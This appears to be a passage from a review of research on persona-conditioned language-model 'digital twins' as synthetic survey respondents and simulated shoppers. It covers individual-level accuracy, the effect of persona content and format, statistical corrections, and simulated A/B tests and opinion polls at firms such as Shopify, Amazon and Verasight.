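Companies and governments already hold people's age, income and education, so a demographic persona is the easiest kind to build. It can help only as far as those facts predict people's answers. Hu and Collier measured this for text-labelling tasks where the right label is a matter of opinion. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), they found that persona variables explained only a small share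 of the variation in people's labels. Adding the variables to a prompt shifted a model's predictions modestly, though by more than chance. Even a model that used such facts perfectly would miss most of the differences between people's answers, as in Suchecki and Florès's European data.

Taday Morocho and colleagues tested whether two small open models could reproduce the answers of American respondents to the World Values Survey. They asked each model 31 questions, once without a persona and once with eight facts about the respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Llama-2-13B gave the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without the facts and 36.6% with them. Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random answers would have matched 27.3% of the time. Neither overall change was statistically significant, although the team write in their summary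 that personas significantly worsen performance "in many cases".

The facts did shift errors from some groups to others. Accuracy for the roughly 500 low-income respondents rose by 1.9 points with Llama and 1.6 points with Qwen, while Llama's accuracy for people with higher education fell by 0.9 points. This would fit a base model that by default answers like someone fairly well off. The largest changes were in very small groups, where chance has a large effect. Both models are weak by current standards, but GPT-4.1, the much stronger model Peng and colleagues used, also gained little accuracy from 14 demographic facts.

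Demographic details can also lead a model to infer traits that the prompt doesn't mention. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes this problem, which George Gui and Olivier Toubia had identified earlier. If a prompt gives someone's age as 65, the model may also respond as if the person were retired, in poorer health or on a lower income, because these traits go together in its training text. A researcher who changes only the age in a persona may therefore change several traits at once, without knowing which.

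### Earlier answers on retirement and health

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built two sets of twins of the same people, who were French, German and Spanish respondents to a European survey of people aged 50 and over. One set received seven facts: country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. The other also received the person's answers to about 175 survey questions. Both ran on Qwen3 14B, an open model, because the survey's privacy rules forbid sending the data to a commercial one.

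The team tested 15 questions, withholding one at a time. They also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees as XGBoost does, on other people's answers to each question. For questions with answer categories, the scores below are weighted F1, the average of each option's F1 weighted by how many people chose it.

| Question | Measure | Seven facts | With about 175 answers | Random forest |
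|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Own health | Weighted F1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Needing help to read medical instructions | Weighted F1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Interest earned on savings | Weighted F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

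Twins with the longer persona predicted individuals better on 14 of the 15 questions and tied on the other, but the random forest still beat them on 11. Some of the twins' gain probably comes from answers to questions closely related to the withheld one. For example, a twin asked about recent sadness may have the person's other answers about mood in its persona. Garzón and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that deciding which questions count as related would be subjective, and that the random forest had the same advantage.

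The savings question was how much €2,000 grows to in two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the twins with seven facts gave the correct answer, €2,420. The twins with survey answers made more mistakes, including the common one of ignoring compound interest. The share of twins that would have to change their answer to match the human distribution fell from 58% to 37%. But the F1 score rose only from 0.23 to 0.28, so the longer persona produced more human-looking mistakes but did little to match them to the right participants.

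Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce an American study of 270 working adults, in which knowledge of financial planning, thinking about the future and tolerance of risk all predicted retirement saving, and the effect of each depended on the others. Only the twins with survey answers, here an average of 465 each from the General Social Survey, showed such interactions. The match with people was weak, though the team count it as a success. The interaction between risk tolerance and thinking about the future was negative in the twins (−0.09) but positive in people (0.13), and the twins showed another interaction that people did not. The three factors and their interactions explained 85% of the variation in the twins' saving but only 59% in people's, so the twins were more predictable.

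### Personality scores

A model may fail to infer someone's personality, or it may have a description of the person and still not answer as such a person would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tests for both problems, using 125 Facebook users who had taken a Big Five test and posted at least 25 times. In one condition, the models read a user's posts, typically about 870 words, and filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that user. In the other, they received the user's real scores on the five traits instead of the posts.

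Given a user's posts, GPT-4 missed their openness score by an average of 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model makes errors like these when it gives nearly everyone a high score, which suits a sample whose median is 4.25. Predicting the sample average for every user would also give an error of about 0.5, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Two of the smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had a slightly lower average error, 0.47, without any of the user's writing.

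The study's main baseline makes the models look better than they are, because it draws a random score from a published distribution of American scores. A random draw has about 40% more error than always guessing the average, so a model can beat it just by predicting scores near the average. Across models and traits, errors tended to be largest for people with unusually high or low scores. Longer texts did not reliably improve predictions.

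When personas included people's real scores, only GPT-4 stayed close to people at both ends of the scale, and only for extraversion and neuroticism. The three smaller models drifted towards the middle for at least some people with extreme scores. The task should be almost trivial with the scores supplied, since an extraversion score of 1.5 nearly answers the question of whether someone is outgoing. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so current models may well do better.

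### Four tests of whether a twin's score means the same

Zhang and Ma ask whether a score from a twin can be interpreted like the same score from a person, a question psychologists ask about any new test. Their four studies start with the base model and end with free writing.

The first study used no personas. People and three language models had already given the words that came to mind for the same cue words, and Zhang and Ma selected the cues related to personality, stereotypes and morality. They linked each cue to its responses to form a network. Fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human network and a model's. The models' word clusters resembled the human clusters more than chance would produce, but people's associations were better than any model's at predicting how pleasant or concrete other people find a word. A word such as "reserved" in a persona may therefore have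 somewhat different connotations for the model than for the person it describes.

In the first part of the second study, Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 tests with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about what Toubia and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4.1 mini. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give. The twins reproduced between 5 (Gemma 4) and 11 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) of 16 classic experimental effects, so researchers using different models could reach opposite conclusions about whether twins share human biases.

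The other part used a survey repeated throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. Zhang and Ma told some twins the date of the survey or what was happening at the time. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less. The models could usually give the date or events when asked, but the information barely affected their survey answers. This is a problem for anyone who wants a twin to answer as a person would have in April 2020.

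In the third study, twins predicted people's answers to two Big Five questionnaires from different selections of their other data. Using all the data generally worked best, but the answers most closely related to personality did nearly as well and sometimes better. Demographics alone did worse. Zhang and Ma then checked whether each statement contributed as much to its trait among twins as among people. On the first questionnaire, more than half of the statements did not, and many contributed more among twins. The same openness score can arise for different reasons, and these differed systematically between twins and people. If a researcher uses twins' personality scores to predict something else, part of the result will come from the language model.

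The fourth study compared people's texts with their twins' texts, using English accounts of pandemic memories and Chinese evaluations of a scripted scenario. In English, for all four models, twins with rich personas wrote texts closer in meaning to people's than twins with demographics did. In Chinese, the effect depended on the model, and gpt-oss-120b's texts were further from people's when it had more information. The richer persona did not make the style more human. People mentioned more specific names, places and dates than any of the twins, and their texts varied more in length.

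Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTwin*, built twins of more than 8,500 people from demographic, behavioural and psychological data in a health survey. They report that the twins' written answers were about as similar to the participants' answers as those generated from prompts that already included the real ones. But two patients explaining what worries them about visiting a doctor will often write similar things, so a high similarity score does not show that a twin has captured the particular person it models.

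### Traits and behaviour

These studies mostly measure answers to questions. It is less clear whether a trait score also changes what an agent does, and Taday Morocho and colleagues cite two tests of behaviour with mixed results. Pratelli and Petrocchi gave agents Big Five profiles and found that they reproduced some of the known differences in susceptibility to misinformation between people with different personalities, but diverged systematically on others. Licato and Steinle had models with personas play a strategic game, and the personas changed the play most clearly when an intermediate step translated them into explicit rules of thumb. So a low extraversion score may have little effect on behaviour unless the prompt spells out what a reserved person does in that situation.

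Neither test compares an agent with one particular person. A direct test would record what each person does, build one twin with that person's trait scores and one without, and see which twin behaves more like them. The click studies come closest because their personas included personality data. Those personas did not improve prompted models' exact predictions, but the researchers added or removed the whole persona at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the personality scores.

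### Sixty ways to build a twin

The German Socio-Economic Panel gave Kinzinger and Hartmann enough data to vary several choices together. They drew 500 people at random from 16,055 participants in the 2023 survey and tested every combination of:

- three open models (Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters, Gemma 4 with 26 billion and Ministral 3 with 14 billion)
- five amounts of information, from 38 demographic facts up to those facts plus 728 answers
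- two formats, a written summary or the raw questions and answers laid out as a past conversation
- two ways of answering, directly or after a stretch of written reasoning.

That makes 60 kinds of twin, and each answered the same 183 held-out questions. The table shows two of the models with the raw history and written reasoning.

| Persona | Qwen 3, accuracy | Qwen 3, correlation across people | Gemma 4, accuracy | Gemma 4, correlation across people |
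|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic facts | 71.7% | 0.299 | 74.8% | 0.362 |
| Plus 182 answers | 70.7% | 0.359 | 70.5% | 0.337 |
| Plus 364 answers | 73.5% | 0.468 | 75.5% | 0.454 |
| Plus 546 answers | 75.3% | 0.565 | 77.2% | 0.542 |
| Plus 728 answers | 76.7% | 0.590 | 78.8% | 0.502 |

The study's highest accuracy (78.8%) and highest correlation (0.590) come from different twins. Adding the last 182 answers raised Gemma's accuracy but lowered its correlation. Across all the combinations, going from demographics to the full record added 5.2 percentage points to accuracy and 0.219 to correlation, with most of the gain coming between 182 and 546 answers. As in Peng and colleagues' studies, extra information improved the ranking of people more than it improved accuracy.

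Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 were more accurate with the raw history than with the summary, by 6.2 and 7.2 points on average. Qwen 3 gained 0.8 points, which could be chance. As an example of what a summary loses, Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a woman who chose the lowest rating on a six-point scale for whether she reacts with annoyance when others take attention away from her. The summary reduced this to a statement that she doesn't react this way, which could also describe someone who chose the second-lowest rating.

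However, the raw history was no better than the summary at ranking people. With 182 or 364 answers in the persona, the summary had a higher correlation in all twelve comparisons. With the full record, the two were about equal. The summary also needs about a third as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies pay for). Written reasoning raised Qwen's correlation by 0.073 and Gemma's by 0.036 without changing accuracy much, but Qwen took 21 times as long to answer and Gemma took five times as long.

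Kinzinger and Hartmann added the answers in order of how much each question divides people. A question with evenly spread answers came first, and one that 99% answer the same way came last. This order did no better than a random one. A question can divide people sharply without helping to predict the answer a researcher is interested in.

### Why 0.590 and 0.197 can both be right

Peng and colleagues' twins had a correlation across people of 0.197 with personas of about the same size. The German twins reached between 0.25 and 0.36 with only 38 demographic facts, less than a tenth of the information in Peng and colleagues' full personas. The test questions are therefore a more likely cause of the higher correlations than the way the German twins were built.

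Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly split one survey into persona questions and test questions. They first removed near-duplicates, but the two sets still cover the same subjects. For example, about 10% of the persona questions and 12% of the test questions are about income, so the persona usually includes some facts about a person's finances when the test asks for others. Many of the questions concern jobs, housing, schooling and migration, where one fact can narrow down another. Peng and colleagues asked about surcharges, news headlines and hiring algorithms, and worded some questions differently for different participants.

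The German sample is also more varied. It includes refugees and other migrants, and questions on integration and migration make up 22% of the test. A model that knows whether someone was born in Germany can tell people apart on many of these questions. The averaging method may also contribute. The Fisher transformation gives extra weight to correlations near 1, so a few questions that the persona almost settles can pull up the average. Kinzinger and Hartmann's explanation is that the German panel carries more information about individuals per question than Twin-2K-500. That is probably true for questions from the same panel, but it does not show that the panel would predict reactions to a new product any better.

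The study's main baseline is an empty persona, which contains no personal data. Qwen 3 scored 65 to 66% with the empty persona and 76.2% with the full raw history. The gain was 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 studies. The extra answers helped most on questions where the empty persona did badly. This is good evidence that the personas contributed something. Kinzinger and Hartmann do not report how the average or most common human answer would have scored, or how consistently people would repeat their answers.

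Most of these twins' answers varied about as much as people's, so a twin needed a correlation above 0.5 to beat the average answer. Only 13 of the 60 kinds of twin exceeded that. As a rough estimate, the average answer might therefore have beaten most kinds of twin on questions with ordered answers, though probably not the best ones.

### Choosing and arranging the answers

If spread-out answers don't make a question useful, relevance might. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested this on the 40 purchase questions in Twin-2K-500. They let a language model search for the relevant part of each person's record in three steps:

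1. The model read the purchase questions, without the answers, and proposed six characteristics that might matter.
2. For each characteristic, it collected a person's related survey answers. The researchers checked whether adding them improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products, and two characteristics passed.
3. The model wrote a rule for when each characteristic should affect the decision and in which direction.

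The two characteristics that remained were restraint in spending, based on four survey questions, and a liking for distinctive brands, based on three. One of the seven questions is about whether the person has trouble limiting their spending. In the invented example of the Ohio school administrator, restraint in spending would count against an expensive chair, while a liking for distinctive brands would matter only if the chair's brand were notably common or unusual.

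Deng and colleagues then tested 30 other people on the 20 other products. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, correctly predicted 57.3% of the purchase decisions from the full survey record and 62.3% from only the seven answers and the rule. When the same people were asked again, the predictions matched 55.8% and 62.6% of their new answers, respectively. People repeated their own earlier decisions 85.0% of the time, and a coin toss would match 50%, so even the better twins were closer to chance than to people's own consistency. The search also needed 400 human purchase decisions to learn from, which a company entering a new market may not have.

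A companion study, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), arranged each person's whole record under three headings and tested the resulting profile on all 17 Twin-2K-500 tasks with 100 people. "Background" covered identity, knowledge and beliefs, "decision procedure" covered how the person reasons, including typical mistakes, and "evaluation" covered budget, tastes and attitude to risk. Compared with the raw record, the profile raised accuracy by 1.27 points on GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 points on the larger GPT-5.4 mini. An unstructured profile of the same length, written by the same model, did worse on purchases with both nano and mini.

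Most of the gain came from the evaluation section and appeared on the purchase questions. Adding the evaluation section to the other two raised purchase accuracy by 3.4 points on nano and 2.6 on mini. The section on reasoning and mistakes added almost nothing, even on the tasks designed to reveal mistakes in judgement. This agrees with the earlier finding that twins do not reproduce errors recorded in their personas, although here the prompt described the errors in plain words. The purchase questions make up a third of the score, and when Ye and colleagues gave all 17 tasks equal weight, only the overall gain on mini remained significant.

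Both studies come from the same group and use the same dataset, but they agree with Zhang and Ma's result that the answers most closely related to a trait predict it about as well as the full record. Kinzinger and Hartmann's finding that more answers help is consistent with this, because with 183 test questions on ten subjects, a longer persona is more likely to contain something relevant to each.

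Using a larger base model did not remove the need to choose the right answers. Deng and colleagues gave the full record to OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026), and it did not significantly outperform nano with seven answers. In Park and colleagues' interview study, the advantage of rich personas over demographic ones stayed about as large even with the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

### Text that a model adds

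A language model can also lengthen a short persona by inventing details. Asked to elaborate on a 41-year-old school administrator in Ohio, it might add that she recycles, reads novels and worries about the climate. Each detail is plausible, but similar additions to thousands of personas would skew the whole simulated population in the same direction.

In 2025, Li, Chen, Namkoong and Peng tested personas with model-generated attributes on forecasts of American elections and on opinion surveys. According to Taday Morocho and colleagues, the simulated population moved further from the real outcome as the model generated more attributes.

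Twins of real people are less exposed to this because their personas start from recorded answers, but a model that summarises those answers can still add guesses. Ye and colleagues varied how much the summarising model could infer. At the first level, it could use only what the person had stated. At the second, it could also draw labelled inferences from demographics and from combinations of answers, and at the third it could speculate more freely. Neither higher level significantly improved accuracy on either model. The inferences contain no new data about the person, and the base model could have made them itself when answering the question.

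### Correcting a twin with the person's other answers

Researchers can also leave the persona unchanged and correct the twin's answers afterwards. Peng and colleagues' XGBoost models and Ahn and colleagues' regression needed human answers to the question being predicted. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs human answers only to other questions, so it also works for a question nobody has answered yet.

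The method relies on the fact that a twin can answer anything. Suppose real people have answered m older questions, and their twins have answered the same m questions and the new one. The researcher fits a rule that predicts the twins' answers to the new question, t*, from their answers to the older ones:

t* ≈ β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + βₘtₘ

The same weights then go on the person's real answers, h₁ to hₘ, to give the prediction for the person:

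h* = β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + … + βₘhₘ

Suppose a shop wants to know who would pay extra for evening delivery. Among the twins, the answer tends to lie halfway between the answers to "I hate waiting" and "I pay for convenience". The administrator's twin answers 6 out of 7 because the model treats her as impatient. Her own answers to the two older questions were 3 and 5, so the halfway rule predicts 4. The model was wrong about her, but the link between the three questions was still useful. In practice, Fan and colleagues first put all questions on a common scale, so it doesn't matter if the twins' answers to some of them are too high.

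The test used film ratings by 500 people. Each twin, run on GPT-4.1 mini, received its person's ratings of some films and predicted their ratings of 250 others. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.349 across people. Adding the person's ratings of the other 249 test films to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.406. Using those same ratings in the correction instead raised it to 0.516, so the model had used them poorly in the prompt. Neither comparison includes the simplest rule, which predicts from how generously a person usually rates films and needs no language model.

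On Twin-2K-500, Fan and colleagues corrected 13 sets of twins that differed in model, prompt and persona, and report that the best method raised correlations by 11% to 417%. Even a 417% increase could leave a weak correlation, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.26 is about that large.

The method fails if the relationships between questions differ between twins and people. Fan and colleagues show mathematically that it can work even if twins get individual answers wrong, as long as these relationships carry over from twins to people. For films, they found that the main patterns in twins' and people's ratings overlapped far more than chance would produce. Films may be a favourable case because so much has been written about which ones appeal to the same viewers. Zhang and Ma found that personality statements have different weights among twins than among people, which suggests that the relationships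 will not always carry over.

Zhang and Ma also tried simpler corrections on their personality data. Reshaping the twins' answers to match the human distribution consistently lowered the correlations across people. Correcting each statement's average removed most of the error in average trait scores but hardly changed those correlations. Fan and colleagues' method probably matches individuals better because it uses each person's own answers.

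## Predicting what groups of people do

Most companies that buy simulated respondents need to predict what customers will do as a group, not what any one customer will do. For example, a furniture shop choosing between two versions of its product page wants to know which version sells more chairs, regardless of who buys them. Twins that copy their own people poorly can still answer this kind of question if their errors cancel out in the totals.

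### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

When one twin wrongly answers yes and another wrongly answers no, the errors cancel and the total stays right. This happened with the imagined twins of the 3,600 wealthy people in EY's survey.

Something similar happened in a test by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 respondents and had it predict whether each one approved of President Trump. The predicted approval rate was only about four points off, but the model wrongly classed about 20% of those who disapproved as approving. If roughly half the respondents disapproved, those mistakes alone would have raised the predicted rate by about ten points, so mistakes in the other direction must have cancelled much of that.

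The cancelling works only if the mistakes point in different directions. Let b be an error that all the twins share, and let s be the standard deviation of the errors that differ from twin to twin. The average of n twins then typically misses the truth by

√(b² + s²/n)

Adding twins reduces the error that comes from individual twins but not the error they share. With a shared error of 6 points and individual errors of 30 points, the group estimate is off by 6.7 points with 100 twins and 6.0 points with 10,000.

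Verasight's later, more elaborate system, THESEUS, behaves almost exactly like this. It draws demographic profiles from Census Bureau data, adds political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 interviews, and asks GPT-5.4 how likely each simulated person is to give each answer. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If their errors had been independent, the increase would have cut the average error by two thirds, to about 2 points.

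Twins share errors because they share a base model. If the model overestimates how many people have heard of a news event, every twin is a little too likely to have heard of it. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that language models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes when estimating opinions. They found much less evidence that the models used respondents' other characteristics accurately. Such a stereotype shifts the answers of thousands of simulated Republicans in the same direction.

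Comparing two versions of something removes some of the shared error, because a tendency that applies equally to both versions drops out of the difference:

simulated difference = real difference + (error on version B − error on version A)

Suppose real shoppers add a chair to the cart on 4% of visits to version A of a product page and 5% of visits to version B, while simulated shoppers do so on 30% and 33%. The simulated rates are far too high, but they rank the two versions correctly. The ranking can be wrong if the change affects simulated shoppers differently from people. For example, if version B has better photographs and a shorter description, an agent that reads only text will see the shorter description but not the better photographs, and may prefer version A.

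### Fifty shops on Shopify

An A/B test randomly assigns each visitor to one of two versions of a page and compares what the two groups do. A simulated test replaces the visitors with agents. The usual score is directional accuracy, the share of tests in which the agents favour the version that real people favoured.

The commerce company Shopify has tested this with a system called SimGym. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 50 real shops in 16 countries that had compared two visual themes in live A/B tests. The outcome was the change in the add-to-cart rate, the share of visits in which someone puts a product in the cart.

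The personas come from each shop's clickstream, its log of what visitors viewed, searched for and bought. The software sorts past sessions into five clusters by features such as length, number of searches and money spent. GPT-5 lists the kinds of product viewed in each cluster and scores shoppers on price sensitivity, depth of browsing, and interest in luxury, performance and ethical products. Price sensitivity depends on the gap between the most expensive product someone viewed and the average price they paid. Each agent receives one shopper profile, one product to look for, and an instruction not to buy by default. The instruction counters prompted models' strong tendency to buy in the click studies.

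These sessions did not overlap with the A/B tests, so the personas could not contain the test results. The agents browsed the live shops using the page text and screenshots. Each simulation had 600 agents and took about five minutes. The results below are averages of two simulations per shop.

| Agents | Agreement with real shoppers on direction | Correlation with the size of the real change |
|---|---|---|
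| Gemini 3 Flash, full persona | 77% | 0.55 |
| Same, without screenshots | 70% | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS, full persona, without screenshots | 59% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, product and buying instruction only | 44% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, product only | 51% | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full persona, no memory of earlier steps | 42% | 0.00 |

The 95% interval for the 77% runs from 66% to 87%, so these agents do better than a coin toss. Their true accuracy may be somewhat below 77%, because a correlation of 0.55 implies agreement on direction in about 69% of shops if the real and simulated changes are bell-shaped and centred on zero. A coin toss is also a weak baseline if most redesigns help. For example, if the new theme had won in 35 of the 50 shops, always choosing it would have scored 70%.

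Without the shopper profiles, the agents lost all ability to predict. Li and colleagues conclude that the simulation depends on the differences between shopper groups captured in the profiles. The results fit that explanation, but varied profiles might be enough even if they don't describe the shop's own customers. Giving each shop the profiles of another shop's customers would separate the two explanations.

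Adding agents helped only up to a point, as the formula predicts. Agreement with the real tests rose from 67% with 50 agents to 73% with 300, then barely changed up to 700. The remaining disagreement probably comes from both errors the agents share and noise in the real tests, since a live experiment can also point the wrong way by chance. Fewer agents would also make a simulation less repeatable. In an earlier paper on *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) tried the first version of the system on 20 shops. Two identical simulations agreed on the direction in about 51% of shops when each used 50 agents, and in 73% when each used 700.

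The 20 shops in that version had changed their theme, so the researchers compared sales behaviour before and after the change and had to rule out other causes, such as promotions and seasons. Randomised tests are much better evidence, but in the newer study the researchers still kept only shops with substantial visual changes and enough traffic. They also measured the result only among "skimmers", who make up 64.5% of sessions once people who leave immediately are excluded. This choice probably matters little, because the change among skimmers correlated at 0.89 with the change across the whole shop.

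### Forty tests at Amazon

Amazon researchers tested a simpler method, without any browsing, in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues, 2026). They took 40 past marketing tests, each comparing designs of one element of a web page. Half measured click-through rate, the share of people who click, and half measured subscriptions. The researchers showed screenshots of the designs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under 935 personas, which a language model had written from anonymised shopping records. The personas are not meant to represent any individual.

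Agents were asked in four ways. They saw either one design at a time or both together, and answered either with yes or no or with a score from 1 to 10.

| Question format | Directional accuracy, click-through | Directional accuracy, subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One design at a time, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One design at a time, score | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Both designs together, yes or no | 0.45 | 0.80 |
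| Both designs together, score | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Every row uses the same personas and tests, and changing only the wording of the question raises click-through accuracy from below chance to 0.75. Benomar and colleagues suggest that an agent can't calibrate a score without something to compare the design with. A model biased towards high scores will rate both designs highly if it evaluates them separately, but showing them side by side forces a comparison, which cancels out the bias.

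With 20 tests per measure, 0.75 means 15 correct predictions and 0.40 means 8. The 95% interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%, and for 16 out of 20 from about 56% to 94%. Random guessing would get at least 15 of 20 right about 2% of the time, but the team tried four formats on the same tests, so the chance that at least one would score that well by luck is about 8%. Pooling the two measures gives 31 correct out of 40, which is very unlikely to be luck. The agents therefore predict better than chance, but their true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%.

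The best format also changed with the model. Across all 40 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 78% right when asked to score both designs, but Claude Opus 4.5 got only 60% right that way and did better with yes-or-no answers (75%). The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 70% right with scores and 75% with yes-or-no answers. These differences between the two side-by-side formats are not statistically significant, but a company that switched from Sonnet to another model and kept its question format would not know whether the 78% accuracy still applied.

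The choice of tests is another reason for caution. Benomar and colleagues started with more than 50 click-through tests and 40 subscription tests, and dropped those whose real outcome was ambiguous. They kept a test only if the probability that its apparent result was correct was at least 80% for click-throughs or 70% for subscriptions. Predictions can't be scored against an unknown answer, but a company can't tell in advance which of its tests will be ambiguous. If the agents had performed at chance on 50 excluded tests, their accuracy on all 90 would have been about 62%. The added errors would cost a company little money, though, because they would mean choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal designs.

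The type of persona affected the scores, though 20 tests are too few to rank the types precisely. The full personas scored 0.75 for click-through and 0.80 for subscriptions, while personas reduced to demographic facts scored 0.65 and 0.30. Personas from a public dataset of Amazon purchases scored 0.70 and 0.90, so a company may not need its own customer records. Personas built from film reviews scored 0.65 and 0.60.

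Claude with no persona scored 0.45 and 0.65, but this baseline was a single reply, while the personas produced 935 replies with the order of the designs shuffled. Some of the personas' gain may therefore come from averaging out a preference for whichever design appears first. Running the model 935 times without a persona, with the designs shuffled in the same way, would show how much.

Random samples of 500 personas did as well as all 935, and even samples of 100 scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on click-through and between 0.82 and 0.86 on subscriptions. A more representative set of customers did worse on click-through than a set of heavy users (0.60 against 0.75), apparently because the records of occasional customers contained too little information. When a customer had fewer than about 20 purchases, the model fell back on generic reasoning. For picking a winner, detailed personas mattered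 more than a representative sample, which would be unusual in an ordinary survey.

Other simulations are less accurate or less thoroughly tested. SimAB (Benomar and colleagues) generates personas from screenshots of the two versions being tested, and it agreed with the real result in 67% of 47 tests. The margin of error is about 13 points, so this is compatible with the scores at both Shopify and Amazon. *PAARS* (Mansour, Perelli and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Amazon study, extracts personas from shopping histories and gives the agents tools for searching and viewing products. The researchers chose to compare agents with customers as groups, not one by one. Personas brought the group of agents closer to real shoppers but left a gap. The researchers also ran a first simulated A/B test and compared it with human results.

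### Replacing the live test

Predicting the correct direction in three tests out of four is useful, but not enough to justify skipping the live test. A simulation must meet further statistical conditions to stand in for real users.

The first follows from the formula for the simulated difference. The agents' error must be the same on both versions, or at least differ by much less than the effect the company cares about. This is harder for small effects. If the agents' bias favours version B by half a percentage point, they will choose wrongly whenever version A is really better by less than that, however many agents the company runs. Benomar and colleagues turned public ratings of books, jokes and films into thousands of simulated comparisons and found that, as expected, the agents chose correctly more often when the real difference was larger.

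A company can't check this condition from the simulation alone, so it has to simulate past A/B tests with known results and measure how far the simulated results differ from the real ones. The new test must also resemble those past tests. Tests of colour schemes and page layouts give little guidance about a price rise, because the agents' bias may be quite different there. In statistical terms, once the company knows the simulated result, the kind of change being tested should provide no further information about the real result.

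The company also has to include the uncertainty from past tests in its new prediction. SimGym's correlation of 0.55 means simulated changes account for about 30% of the variance in real changes across shops (0.55² = 0.30). For a new shop similar to those 50, the simulation narrows the likely range of the real effect by only about 16%, since √(1 − 0.30) = 0.84. A confidence interval calculated from the 600 agents would be much narrower than that range and wrong, because it measures only how much the result would vary if the company ran more agents of the same kind.

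Simulated users can also shorten a live test instead of replacing it, if each real visitor has a twin whose behaviour helps predict theirs. At the correlation Peng and colleagues found, this would reduce the number of visitors needed by at most about 4%, the same limit as for surveys.

### Simulated surveys

When the real outcome is a survey answer, the simulation has to reproduce what people tell a researcher, whether or not they would act on it. One of the most favourable results comes from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the toothpaste and soap maker Colgate-Palmolive. In 2025 they compared simulated consumers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys in which people rated how likely they were to buy personal-care products.

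Models asked directly for a rating from 1 to 5 tend to give unrealistic distributions of answers. One study instead had the model write its reaction in a sentence, then compared the meaning of that sentence with reference statements for each point on the scale. This method reached about 90% of human repeat reliability, the agreement expected if people were surveyed again.

The 90% is a normalised score for products, so it supports using simulated consumers to find which of several toothpastes people like best on average. It doesn't measure whether each simulated consumer matches a person. It also doesn't measure how many people would buy, because stated intentions and purchases can differ widely. Aaru's co-founder claims they do in wealthy heirs' decisions about their parents' wealth managers.

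Estimating actual levels is harder than ranking products. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* compared simulated answers about product awareness, use and demand with a nationally representative survey. The simulated answers were off by an average of 19.8 points and greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee. They also inflated the figures for well-known brands, as one would expect if the model's estimates depend on how often people write about a brand.

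Accuracy on opinion polls also depends on how much has been written about a question. THESEUS missed by 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. But it missed by 12.8 points on whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela, and by 11.0 on the federal budget. Party, ideology and past vote almost determine whether someone approves of a president, and thousands of published polls cover that question. The same traits are much less informative about whether someone has followed a news story. In an earlier Verasight study with GPT-5.2, the average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology.

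THESEUS missed by 6.6 points on average, about as much as a truly random sample of 30 to 40 people would. That makes it a poor substitute for a national poll, but it still provides some information and costs far less than an interview.

The Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith found exaggerated differences between groups, but the THESEUS simulations understated the differences between political parties, making Republicans not conservative enough and Democrats not liberal enough. Their errors were 10.4 to 13.8 points within parties but 6.6 for the whole sample, where mistakes about one group partly cancelled mistakes about another.

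The difference may arise because THESEUS estimates each person's party, ideology and past vote with separate models. Some of its Republicans may therefore be assigned a liberal ideology or a Democratic vote, which would pull the group towards the middle. Whatever the cause, a pollster who knows only that simulated groups are biased can't tell which way to correct them without surveying real people.

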